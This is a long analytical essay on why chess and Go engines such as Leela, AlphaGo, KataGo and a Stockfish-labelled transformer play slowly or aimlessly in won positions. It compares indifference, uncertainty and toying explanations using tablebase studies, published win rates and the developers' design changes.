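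Each pawn move or capture restarts the fifty-move count, which gives the winning side more room to delay. A pawn can make at most six moves from its starting square, so a side with four unmoved pawns could restart the count up to 24 times. It could also move a knight around for 20 moves between pawn advances, as in Tanseco's game, without causing a draw under this rule. Moving one piece back and forth is riskier, because AlphaZero's rules made a third repetition of a position an automatic draw.

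We can estimate how strongly the deadline would push a learning engine to mate. A player who mates on 5% of turns misses 50 chances in a row about 8% of the time. Waiting at the start of the count is therefore worth about 0.92, which is 0.08 less than mating at once. That gap is larger than the 0.05 the search needed in the earlier example, so the engine would begin to mate sooner. Draws would then become rarer, and the pressure to improve would weaken. On this rough model, training removes the delays that often turn a win into a draw and leaves the rest.

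Some weaker programs do draw winning positions. Lichess describes a bot that only had to promote a pawn and mate with the queen, but drew under the fifty-move rule some 82 moves later. Another bot had two queens against a bare king and drew by repetition. Neither game shows that the cause was a tie in value between winning moves, since a bot can also fail to win because it can't find the mate.

Leela's network rarely plays a move that gives up a simple win. Haque and colleagues tested its moves in 20,743 positions with a king and queen against a king, and a strong network made no mistakes, even without search. But they did not count a failure to make progress as a mistake, so a network with a perfect score can still delay the win.

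A designer can also train an engine directly on deadlines. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) does this for a form of Go on a small board in which White wins by making any group of stones permanently safe. The network predicts the chance of winning within d moves, for every d up to 30. A win on the 12th move counts as a success for deadlines of 12 or more and as a failure for shorter ones. A single deadline of 20 would treat a win in 3 moves and a win in 20 as equal. The method therefore changes the deadline during self-play, usually to keep the predicted chance of meeting it near 50%.

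### Tablebases that measure a different distance

A tablebase that stores a distance can also break the tie, but the result depends on which distance it stores. A table of depth to mate always leads to the shortest mate.

Many tables instead store the distance to the next capture or pawn move. This is useful because the shortest route to mate might go more than fifty moves without either one and end in a draw. It also guarantees progress, since a game can contain only so many captures and pawn moves, and a player who keeps reaching the next one while preserving the win must eventually deliver mate.

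The moves can look absurd, however. Suppose White has two queens against a king and a pawn, and can force mate in two moves. White can also take the pawn with a queen, which the black king will then capture. That leaves White with a queen against a bare king, which is still a win but may need another ten moves. Taking the pawn takes one ply and the mate takes three, so a table that minimises the distance to the next capture ranks the pawn capture first.

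The same measure favours a pawn push over a quiet move that prepares mate. It can also favour offering a piece that the opponent is forced to take.

These sacrifices differ from the ones LCZero described in 2018, which raised Leela's estimated chance of winning. An engine using a table of distances to the next capture might give away a piece even when the win is already certain, because the table ranks that winning move first. So adding the missing tables to Leela might not have ended the odd play. One poster in the thread started by Brausch suggested using Nalimov or Lomonosov tables, which store the true distance to mate, so that "the trolling might not be so noticeable". Those tables would help only once few enough pieces remained on the board.

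### From aimless delay to a pattern

If all winning moves have equal value to an engine, that is enough to explain delay, even if the engine has no preference for long games. In most won positions, many moves keep the win and few bring mate closer. If one winning move in 30 gives mate and the engine chooses among them arbitrarily, it will take about 30 turns to finish.

But arbitrary choice can't fully explain the delays, because Leela usually does win eventually. Suppose that a mate requires three correct moves in a row, that each is one of 30 winning moves, and that any other move puts the engine back at the start. An engine that chose arbitrarily would find the mate within fifty turns less than 1% of the time, and would draw nearly all such endings. Leela may avoid this because search finds mates that are close enough, or because values fall as the fifty-move draw approaches. A prior that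 gives more weight to useful moves would also help.

Arbitrary choice doesn't explain a consistent style either. According to *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (glbchess64, 2020), most people regarded Leela as an engine that grinds its opponents down instead of going for the quickest mate. That reputation isn't a measurement, but if Leela does delay in a characteristic way, something must break ties between winning moves in the same direction each time. The reward doesn't break them, but a learned preference for longer games could, and so could a much more mundane habit.

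One such habit may be a preference for safe moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined the move a recent Leela network would choose at each layer. In thousands of chess puzzles, the middle layers preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Some of the winning moves gave immediate checkmate. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%.

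The researchers then changed the network's internal activity so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety had overridden the solutions. An engine with a preference like that as its prior would tend to choose a quiet win over a mating sacrifice when both are equally good.

The puzzles don't test this, because each had one clearly superior move. Search usually corrected the network in them. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, because that move also had a higher value. If the safe move won too, the difference in value guiding the search would be much smaller. The network they tested is also newer than the ones in the games from 2018 to 2020, and a preference for safety would not explain why White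 promoted two pawns to knights in Tanseco's game.

A direct test would use won positions in which a tablebase confirms both a quick win and a slow one. Researchers could record Leela's prior and Q for each move, then reduce the network's preference for safety and see whether the games get shorter. If they did, that preference would be at least part of how Leela chooses between winning moves. If Leela still chose the slower win far more often than expected from its priors and values, the indifference explanation would be incomplete.

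## When the engine is not sure it is winning

An engine may win slowly because several winning moves tie. It may also score the slow move higher than the quick one, either because the slow move is safer or because the engine has misjudged the position. Safety and misjudgment are both versions of the uncertainty explanation. The preference for safety is easiest to see in Go, where a program can give up many points and still win.

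### Winning by half a point

Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture groups of stones they completely enclose. The player who moves second gets extra points, called komi. In DeepMind's matches komi was 7.5 points, and the half point makes a draw impossible. A large lead often depends on a group that the opponent might still capture. Protecting that group makes the win more certain but gives up points elsewhere.

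Suppose one move wins by 20 points with probability 0.97, and another wins by half a point with probability 0.99. On the scale from −1 to +1, their values are 0.94 and 0.98, so a program that counts only wins plays the second move. It gives up 19.5 points of margin for two percentage points of winning chance. A program that maximised its average margin would play the first. If every loss were by 30 points, the first move would average 18.5 points and the second about 0.2.

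AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing predecessor to AlphaZero, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point in May 2017. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told reporters afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin. He said it will "always take what it thinks is the most certain path to victory".

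Hassabis's second claim doesn't follow from his first. A program that ignores the margin might give up points to make the win safer, or because it rates two moves as equally likely to win, at 99.9%, and has no reason to prefer the one that gains more points. Uncertainty explains only the first case, and Hassabis gave no figures for individual moves that we could use to tell which it was.

Some professionals doubted that slow play was always safe. Andy Okun (2017), in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, reports that the version that beat Ke Jie was three stones stronger than the 2016 version, meaning that the older program needed a three-stone head start to make the games even. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cautioned that this might not translate to handicaps against humans. Professional players suggested that the reason might be AlphaGo's tendency to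 play slowly when ahead, which could let its opponent catch up. If the older program did lose games that way, its slow moves were less safe than it estimated.

### What AlphaGo's win rates show

Every game in AlphaGo's earlier match against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, ended in a resignation, so there are no final margins to examine. Some moves still looked suspicious. Kierulf noted in *Four More Games*, after the first game, that a professional had called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack". Kierulf, who writes Go software, wondered whether AlphaGo already knew it was winning and was removing the opponent's remaining possibilities in that area. He said he would love to see its evaluation of the move.

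DeepMind published some of AlphaGo's evaluations for the fifth game in a commentary by Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let one of its groups die. Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that the choice was foolish by human standards but barely changed AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning. The dead stones later helped it make a large gain at the bottom of the board. AlphaGo's estimate was 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144.

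By these estimates, losing the group did AlphaGo little harm. They don't show that AlphaGo rated losing the group as safer than saving it, because Fan doesn't give the estimate for the saving move. Fan says AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early. The game was also far from won at that point, so this is a poor example of delaying a certain win.

AlphaGo's solid play later in the game is a better example. At move 100, already well ahead, it made a modest jump when it could have protected its territory in the centre, and Fan took this as a sign that its estimate was very high. By move 144 its planned continuation led to only a small win, but Fan considered its endgame calculation reliable enough to trust that result.

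A game that AlphaGo played against itself shows how easily spectators can misread these moves. Fan reports in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that, at one stage, two top professionals thought the game was "totally one-sided" in White's favour. AlphaGo judged it nearly even, giving White a 51.5% chance of winning. If White had then played a quiet move, a spectator who shared the professionals' view might have thought AlphaGo was dawdling in a won game.

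White's move 126 in the same game lost territory for no visible benefit. Fan calls it a mistake, though he says AlphaGo may favour the clearest variations. A preference for safe wins can't explain the move, since Black was the slight favourite. Ten moves later White again seemed to give points away, and Fan and the professionals spent several hours working out the move's purpose. White's chance of winning soon rose to 65%. A move that appears to lose points may be an error, or it may gain something that strong players need hours to find.

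### Yudkowsky's reading, and the fourth game

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to the whole Lee Sedol match. He wrote the essay after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. Professionals had thought the first two games favoured Lee until quite late. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been falling steadily, through small mistakes that left the territory looking balanced. He wrote that AlphaGo "doesn't care how many points it wins by", so a person counting points could not tell how likely it was to win.

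He used the match to illustrate a general point about optimisation. People expect a strong player to build a visible lead because that is how people try to win. AlphaGo's objective didn't include a visible lead, and the strongest play turned out not to require one.

Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength from Lee. If its design was still basically the one DeepMind had described, it played every game as if against another AlphaGo and probably had no model of humans. This also counts against the toying reading, because a program with no model of humans has no basis for choosing moves that would upset one.

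Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), it had a strong position for the first half, but Lee found a brilliant move at 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake at 79. Yudkowsky had argued in his essay that when AlphaGo and a professional disagree about a move, we should assume the professional is wrong. He added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated the essay. He now thought AlphaGo probably played many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were.

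A safe lead also doesn't explain the odd moves in game 4, which AlphaGo played after its chance of winning had dropped. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or future opportunities. A program that ignores the margin does not try to keep a loss small, so it can waste points when behind as well as when ahead.

Yudkowsky's other caveat was that near-even games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of superhuman play. He doesn't explain how, but rollouts could plausibly produce them. In 2016 AlphaGo evaluated positions partly with rollouts, which are fast, semi-random games played to the end. When a program has a large lead, it wins nearly all of its rollouts whichever move it tries, so good and slack moves get almost the same estimate. The program then plays loosely until its lead is small enough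 for its moves to affect the result again. If this happened, the close games came from saturation of the estimates, and AlphaGo's slack moves belong under the indifference explanation.

Fan's win rates support the main part of Yudkowsky's reading, at least for game 5. Hassabis quoted a commentator who called it "a close game throughout", but AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 84% by move 90 of 280. Yudkowsky expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years. The 2017 version still won by half a point, so narrow wins were not just a flaw of the 2016 program. But that version also used Monte Carlo search, so the result doesn't rule out his alternative.

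### Whether a small lead is really safer

Go players objected to the safety argument. In the 2016 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, yamiyodare complained that AlphaGo couldn't tell which of several certain wins was the largest. Another user, Bill Spight, pointed out that it takes a smaller mistake to lose a smaller lead. He thought AlphaGo's slight misstep at move 262 of the fifth game might have lost it a point. A mistake that size would lose a game in which AlphaGo led by half a point.

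One reply was that AlphaGo's estimate already includes this risk. That is right in principle, because a program that wins 99% of its games from a position does so despite its later mistakes. Spight answered that the estimate has its own error. AlphaGo also learned its estimates from games between versions of itself, so if both sides overlook the same kind of move, the oversight never lowers the estimate. A later post in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* argued that extra points protect against such oversights and could be worth a tiny drop in the estimated chance of winning.

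Spight also thought that many of these moves looked silly rather than safe. Another user noted that professionals simplify when they are ahead. Their safe moves usually protect something, though, while giving up a point in a finished corner protects nothing. A tie between moves explains that loss better than caution does. When a slack move does remove a danger, whether the trade is good depends on how accurate the engine's estimates are. Researchers can measure that accuracy in positions with a known solution.

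### Leela and Stockfish against perfect play

Haque and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, compared Leela's moves with a tablebase in nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces. They used every position in which a wrong move could change the result, about 20.7 million in all. They tested version 0.27 of Leela with two networks: a strong one from 2021, and a weak one that had received only 60 training updates since its random start. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

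| Leela's setup | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 2,062,448 | 10.0% |
| Weak network, 400 simulations | 171,949 | 0.83% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,586 | 0.23% |
| Strong network, 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in any three-piece ending. More than half of its 714 errors came from endings with one pawn on each side. In queen against rook endings, search removed every error in positions close to mate, but some errors remained in positions further from it.

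Search sometimes replaces a good move with a worse one. In one position, a king move to b5 wins and a king move to d6 only draws. Leela's network gave the winning move a slightly higher prior (0.0728 against 0.0702), but it gave the position after the drawing move a higher value (0.2834 against 0.2707). A small search therefore switched to the drawing move, and a longer search switched back. The same thing happened in the pawn ending from the previous section, where the network alone had favoured the winning pawn advance.

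In a third position, Leela's network and search were both wrong. Leela valued a king move that only drew at 0.9144, higher than either of two winning moves, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to choose a winning one. So Leela's network can rate a draw as nearly won and a forced win as close to even. A player with such estimates might reasonably pass over a quick win if it rated a slower one more accurately.

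But Haque and colleagues did not count moves that merely lengthen a win, which they leave to future work. Their results show how often Leela misjudges a position badly enough to spoil it, about once in 29,000 positions with search, but not how often a smaller misjudgement lengthens a win.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to a 1% sample of some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela 0.29.0 made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. The hardest ending for both was a bishop and knight against a pawn, where Stockfish spoiled 4.34% of its wins and Leela 3.36%.

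These engines were probably weaker than the ones that play in tournaments. The researchers limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest that its strength-limiting option allows, and aimed for the same level with Leela. Their version of Leela spoiled nearly 1% of wins with a queen against a bare king, while the strong network that Haque and colleagues tested spoiled none. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a full-strength engine makes mistakes.

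Some of the errors came in positions that people find very easy. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, a human would normally take the pawn if possible. Yet 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in this ending came when it was attacking the pawn, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. These mistakes threw away the win, though someone watching an engine ignore a free pawn might well suspect mockery.

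Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions per move in four of the harder sets. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela still made fewer.

### KataGo in half-point endings

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), the Alberta group's study of Go, tests Spight's objection more directly. It tests KataGo 1.12.4, a strong open-source Go program based on AlphaZero, starting with 22 endgame problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White moves first and wins by exactly half a point with perfect play. A separate program can solve a modified version of each problem exactly by dividing the board into independent areas.

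KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of the original problems on its own and in 73.6% with a search of 100 visits. The researchers also built easier sets by playing out perfect games from some of the problems and by removing parts of one large problem. On 126 positions from the perfect games, the success rate rose from 94.3% without search to 98.3% with it. On 371 positions from the large problem, it was above 99% with or without search.

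More search did not always help. When the researchers raised the limit in steps from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. It had given both winning and losing moves high win rates, so it had little basis for telling them apart. In another problem, KataGo, playing White, could win with a single move, but its win rates for all the moves stayed below 40%.

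Husna and Müller also had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play against the exact solver. Starting from winning positions in the perfect games, it kept the win 90.8% of the time. Many of the positions are unusually tricky, and a cautious engine would try to reach a half-point lead with nothing left to misplay. Still, Spight was right that a narrow lead can be dangerous, even for a program far stronger than any human. The study also mentions that Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit particular weaknesses in KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games even when KataGo used some search, so its blind spots can be large.

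The study also measured something closer to the slack move itself. In 345 positions from the large problem, one kind of move clearly gained more in its own area than anything else on the board. With 100 visits, the strong network chose a winning move in every one of these positions, but a move with the largest local gain in only 73.8%. The researchers conclude that KataGo concentrates on finding any win, even though its training also takes the score into account. It isn't clear whether the locally weaker moves were safer or simply tied with the better ones.

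All these measurements apply to particular engine versions. Stockfish has since moved from version 15.1 to 19 and changed its evaluation, and newer networks for Leela and KataGo may make fewer mistakes. Better estimates would make misjudgement a less likely explanation for delay, but they would not help an engine choose between two moves that are both certain to win.

### Why uncertainty favours short games

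A player who sometimes makes mistakes has a good reason to finish quickly. Suppose each move carries a 0.1% chance of an error that spoils the win. The chance of getting through n extra moves safely is 0.999ⁿ, so the player would lose about 2% of won games by playing 20 extra moves and about 16% by playing 180, roughly the length of the delay in the June 2020 game.

A longer game can still be safer if each move becomes easier. If giving up a queen leads to an ending where the risk falls to 0.01% per move, the engine loses only 1.8% of its wins over 180 moves, slightly less than over 20 moves at the original risk. Uncertainty can therefore explain sacrifices that simplify the game. This fits Leela's habit in 2018 of giving away a piece to turn an estimated 99% chance of winning into a tablebase win, and a Go program that gives up points to protect a threatened group.

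Wandering doesn't bring this benefit. After White moved a knight around for 50 moves in Tanseco's game, it still had the same work to do to win, and the extra moves had given it more chances to go wrong. An uncertain engine would need some reason to rate each knight move as safer than making progress. A network could have learned a strange preference like that, but there is no sign of it in the record.

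Wandering may carry very little risk, though. At the error rate that Haque and colleagues found for the strong network with search, 180 moves of wandering would lose about 0.6% of wins. Without search, they would lose about 34%. These figures are rough, because the study counted every position equally, included drawn ones, and covered at most four pieces. But they suggest that an engine with search can wander through a simple ending with almost no risk to the win. If so, uncertainty gives the engine little reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain why the engine wanders.

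Even when a long delay carries a large total risk, each move adds only a little. At a risk of 0.1% per move, one wasted move lowers the chance of winning by about 0.001. In the earlier example with 800 simulations, a mating move needed a lead of about 0.05 to overcome a strong prior for shuffling. The search chooses one move at a time, so it can keep accepting a loss of 0.001 until the total reaches 16%. A wandering engine might therefore have values that accurately reflect its own mistakes, but the difference in value between a faster and a slower win is too small to change any single move.

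Some training methods remove even that pull. In *Leela endgame training?*, the thread about Leela's aimless queen ending, one reply blamed the way developers rescored training games, and another explained the method. Once a training game was down to five pieces, the developers replaced its eventual result with the tablebase result. In ordinary self-play, a network learns a lower value for a won ending it often spoils, but with rescoring it learns that the ending is a win however badly it would have played the rest.

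The first reply also claimed that Leela did win these endings, but only after shuffling its pieces until the fifty-move draw was close. This is a forum user's impression, not a measurement. If it is accurate, uncertainty is a poor explanation, because an engine unsure of winning would have good reason to start early, before a single mistake could forfeit the win. The delay fits better with Leela rating several moves as equally good until the fifty-move limit separates them.

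### Telling the explanations apart from the scores

Comparing Q for a quick win and a slow one, as the previous section suggested, would also help here. A clearly higher Q for the slow move points to uncertainty, and a near-tie close to 1 points to indifference. If both Q values are far below 1, the engine has misjudged a won position, although it could still be nearly indifferent between the two moves.

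The ordinary log of a game isn't quite enough to compare the two moves, because the search may have visited the quick win only a few times, leaving that move's Q little more than the network's first guess. Researchers should give both moves the same number of simulations and repeat the comparison with longer searches. A difference that changes direction between runs is probably noise. If a display shows 100% for both moves, rounding may be hiding the small difference that led the engine to choose one.

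A higher score for the slow move doesn't prove that it is safer. To check, researchers could play many games from each move against the same strong defender. Detecting a difference between win rates of 97% and 99% would take roughly 800 games from each. If the slow move wins more often, it was the safer choice. If it doesn't, the engine's estimate of the risk was wrong, but uncertainty still explains why it chose that move.

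AlphaGo's estimate for the move that would have saved its lost group in game 5 is missing. If that estimate was lower than the one for move 58, AlphaGo gave up the group because it rated the saving move as riskier. If the two estimates were equal, AlphaGo had no preference to explain.

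## What happens when the engine is changed

Programmers have made several changes to engines that affect how they finish won games, mostly to make the engines stronger, more useful or less tedious to watch. The four readings predict different results for some of these changes.

| Reading | A small reason to finish sooner | A weaker opponent | No opponent able to suffer | A real cost for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
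| Toying | Delay continues unless the reason outweighs the wish to delay | More delay | Less delay, if suffering is the point | The engine gives up some results to keep delaying |
| Indifference | Delay mostly stops | More delay, if more moves now look certain to win | No change | Delay stops once the cost shows in the scores |
| Uncertainty | Delay continues where the slow move scores clearly higher | Less delay, if quick wins now look safe | No change | The engine weighs the cost against the risk |
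| Fault | Depends on the fault | No particular change | No change | Delay can continue even when it loses games |

An opponent's weakness can affect an engine's choice in a given position only if the engine has information about the opponent. AlphaZero has no such information, and Leela has it only if someone enters a rating or a name.

### A bonus for shorter wins

In version 0.25, released in spring 2020, Leela's developers gave the engine a slight preference for finishing sooner by adding a moves-left head. With this head, the network learns to predict how many moves are left in a game as well as the result. It can learn this from ordinary self-play games, because the program can count the moves that were left at each position once a game is over.

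The head therefore predicts the length of the game Leela is likely to play, which can be much longer than the shortest mate. If Leela usually takes 60 moves to finish some ending, the head should learn to predict about 60, even if there is a mate in 4.

Leela Chess Zero's developers hoped the search would use these predictions to take shorter routes to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". They also planned to use them while generating training games, so that the network would learn to prefer moves that make progress, even when the bonus was switched off. Finally, they planned to use the predictions to manage the clock and to show them to users.

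Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the prediction enters the search. When Q is above 0.80, a move that should shorten the game gets a bonus on top of its usual score:

bonus = min(slope × moves saved, 0.03) × (1.65·|Q| − 0.65·Q²)

When a win is certain, Q and the second factor are both 1, so the bonus is at most 0.03. When Leela is losing badly, the rule favours longer games instead. The list rounds the slope to 0.00, but Leela Chess Zero's team set it to 0.0027 for a TCEC Season 24 final. At that slope, each move saved adds 0.0027 to the bonus, which reaches its cap at about 11 moves.

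The cap limits how much safety Leela will trade for speed. A bonus of 0.03 offsets the loss from 3 wins in 100 becoming draws, so at any one move Leela shouldn't give up more than that to save time. The engine in the earlier example, with a discount of 0.99, would have given up about 15 wins in 100.

The bonus may also be too small to matter in a short search. In the rough model from the section on rewards, a mating move needed a lead of about 0.05 to overtake a strongly favoured shuffle within 800 simulations. A lead of 0.03 would need about 2,200 simulations, and a lead of 0.0027, the bonus for saving a single move, would need about 270,000. In practice the lead may be bigger than that, because the head has learned that one shuffle tends to be followed by more.

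Some early users tried much stronger settings. A forum post, *The new MLH settings*, recommends a cap of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.3, so the bonus applies in positions that are far from won. The post's reason for using the head is the indifference explanation, that Leela "doesn't care which move to pick" when every move wins easily. The developers later changed the head's default settings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.28.0*.

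There is little evidence that any of this works. *The new MLH settings* reports that Leela "goes for the kill" with the head enabled. In *Lc0 Game Length*, a user named Brian Richardson wrote in 2021 that the head didn't appear to add playing strength but tended to reduce the "trolling" Leela was known for. Neither gives game lengths with the head on and off, so we don't know how large the effect is. The Stockfish replay in June 2020 doesn't help, because the developers had only just begun to train networks with the head, and the Leela that played the original game may not have used one.

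If Richardson is right, pushing Leela towards quick wins didn't visibly change its strength. This suggests that its slow and quick moves were about equally good, as indifference predicts. Leela should have won fewer games after the change if its slow moves had been clearly safer, and more if the delays had often spoiled wins. However, Richardson doesn't report a match, and it would take thousands of games to rule out a small difference.

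If a bonus capped at 0.03 is enough to end most of the shuffling, then any preference Leela had for longer games was smaller than that at a typical move. The toying reading then holds only in a weak form, where the engine prefers to play on but a very small bonus outweighs that preference.

### Won positions in recent versions of Leela

The 2025 releases kept this approach. Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0* describes a large reorganisation of the code that lets several search methods exist side by side, with the original still the default. It lists no new rule for won positions. In November 2025 the developers corrected the last step of the moves-left calculation in one of the software packages that can run the network, according to Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*. This fix suggests that the moves-left head was still in use.

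*Lc0 Status Update*, a team update that Jung (2026) reposted in April, covers faster search, a rewritten training program and a possible move to networks with more outputs. It doesn't mention any change to how Leela finishes games.

Two other settings affect won positions. The first, on by default, lets the search record a position as settled when it finds a checkmate, which is a simple version of the proofs described earlier. The second limits Leela to the winning moves that a tablebase ranks as closest to the next capture or pawn move. It is off by default, and the developers describe it as playing faster "but not necessarily optimally". With it off, Leela can still play a slow win in a position that its tablebases have solved.

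### KataGo counts points as well as wins

Go offers a different way to break ties, because the winner also has a margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo and gave it a reward that depends on both. If x is the final score difference, with positive numbers for a win, the search maximises the average of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board (19 for a full-sized game) and c sets how much points matter. Wu started c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. The arctangent rises steeply near x₀ and flattens out far from it, so KataGo gains little by gambling on an unlikely 80-point win.

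Before each search, KataGo counters saturation by setting x₀, the centre of the curve, to the score it currently expects. If x₀ stayed at zero and KataGo led by 50 points, the curve would be almost flat there, and one more point would be worth about an eighth of what it is worth in an even game. Setting x₀ to 50 restores the full value of the next point.

With c at 0.4 on a full-sized board, that point is worth about 0.013 on the scale from −1 to +1, while a percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. KataGo should therefore give up about two-thirds of a percentage point to gain one point of territory, and about two percentage points to gain three points of territory. In the earlier choice between a 20-point win at 97% and a half-point win at 99%, KataGo would choose the 20-point win unless its estimates were very different.

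So KataGo should play fewer slack moves than AlphaGo did, but Wu did not measure this. He added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. He also trained versions of the program with various parts removed, but none of them lacked the score term. One run did remove the outputs that predict the score and who will own each part of the board, and it needed about 1.65 times as much computation as the main run to reach the same strength. That comparison measured how richer feedback affects learning, so it isn't evidence of how KataGo plays once a game is won.

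KataGo still gives up points in some positions, as Husna and Müller found in their endgame tests. A post in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, apparently by KataGo's developer, describes cases where the search predicts that KataGo will play a move that "loses points to gain winning chances". The uncertainty explanation predicts this trade, and the score term only changes how many points KataGo will give up for a given gain in winning chances.

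A program that plays for a larger margin won't necessarily end the game sooner. Go players end a game by passing, and a program that has already secured its points can keep placing stones that don't change the score. Even a reward that counts every point gives no reason to prefer passing to these moves, so Wu added a tiny bias towards passing when both would give identical scores. He also barred moves in completely safe territory after enough passes in a row. Wu writes that both rules slightly speed up the end of the game.

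Wu's account of training also suggests why a program might play a decided game carelessly. AlphaZero resigned hopeless training games, so it had less training on how they end. KataGo plays them out, but once the losing side's chances have stayed below 5% for five turns, it records fewer positions for training. As those chances approach zero, it keeps only about one position in ten. This is a sensible use of computing time, because a program learns little about winning from decided positions, but it gives the network the least practice in the positions where spectators notice toying.

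Spectators would probably find KataGo harsher than AlphaGo, because it is designed to increase its margin and so keeps taking territory from a player who has already lost. We know this is its aim because Wu wrote it into the formula. AlphaGo's reward included nothing comparable, so its half-point wins are also poor evidence of mercy.

### A chess network trained without games of its own

Leela and KataGo could have developed a preference for long wins during millions of games of self-play, but a chess program trained at Google DeepMind shows that an engine can delay wins without self-play. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used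 in language models, to predict those estimates.

The network never played a game in training and received no reward for winning. It learned from about 15 billion labels, each a number from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without search. The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

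When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an ordinary score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these reports to 100%. A mate in 3 and a mate in 20 got the same label, so the training labels contained no information about which mate was faster.

The labels also lose information in winning positions without a forced mate. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the top bin covers everything above about 99.2%. By their conversion formula, any move that Stockfish scores at about 13 pawns or more falls in that bin, so a position worth 15 pawns gets the same label as one worth 40.

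The resulting program had what Ruoss and colleagues call "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory". In one game against a fairly strong human, their smallest version could have forced mate in 3 with a knight check on h6, but it gave check on d6 instead, which forced mate in 5. Two extra moves are harmless, but the program has no memory of its earlier moves and doesn't plan ahead, so it might choose a different winning plan on the next turn and then switch again. The researchers found that it sometimes failed to finish games it was almost certain to win, and could draw or even lose them, because the small risk of a mistake on each move adds up over a longer game.

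The obvious cause of this play is tied labels, with small errors in the network's predictions deciding among the tied moves. The network can't have learned to tease from the human games in its data, because its labels rated every legal move regardless of which one the human had chosen. It also had no experience of winning, prolonging or enjoying a game. A spectator could still easily have taken its play for toying, particularly against a human.

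Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by using Stockfish to choose some moves. If the network rates each of its top five moves above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. They give no figures in their discussion for how much shorter the games became. Repetitions needed a separate fix because the network's input is only the current position, which doesn't show whether that position has occurred before. The program lowers a move's rating to 50% if the move would immediately cause a draw by repetition.

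Even the program's different results against humans and bots have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve its attitude to them. The largest version was rated 2299 against other bots, far below its rating against humans. The researchers suggest the gap may exist partly because humans resign hopeless positions and bots don't, so the program has to finish more of its games against bots. They add that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that bots may punish its tactical errors more severely. They didn't test these explanations against each other.

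This is the clearest case of indifference among the engines discussed so far, because we know how the tie got into the training data. It shows that an engine can delay a win without self-play or a reward. Leela's delays may have had a different cause, since Leela also has a search and a prior from its own games, so something other than noise could determine which winning move it plays.

### When the engine thinks its opponent is weak

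Toying usually requires a weaker opponent, and Leela has a setting for its opponent's relative strength, called contempt. Contempt makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker (or stronger) than itself. Without it, an engine may accept an early draw against a much weaker player, even though it would probably win by playing on.

*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes the version of contempt that Leela Chess Zero's developers introduced in 2023. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between equal players. The user enters a difference in Elo rating, and the program adjusts the three chances to match. If Leela is the stronger player, the adjusted chances favour a win in some positions that equal players would draw. The search then uses these chances to choose moves.

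Contempt doesn't change the policy prior, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 positions for it to have its full effect. They warn that increasing it makes play gradually more aggressive, "towards overplay". When contempt is extreme, they also recommend raising the threshold for the moves-left bonus from 0.80 to 0.90 or 0.95. They don't give a reason, but inflated winning chances would probably push many unwon positions over the usual threshold, and Leela would start favouring quicker finishes in games it hadn't yet won.

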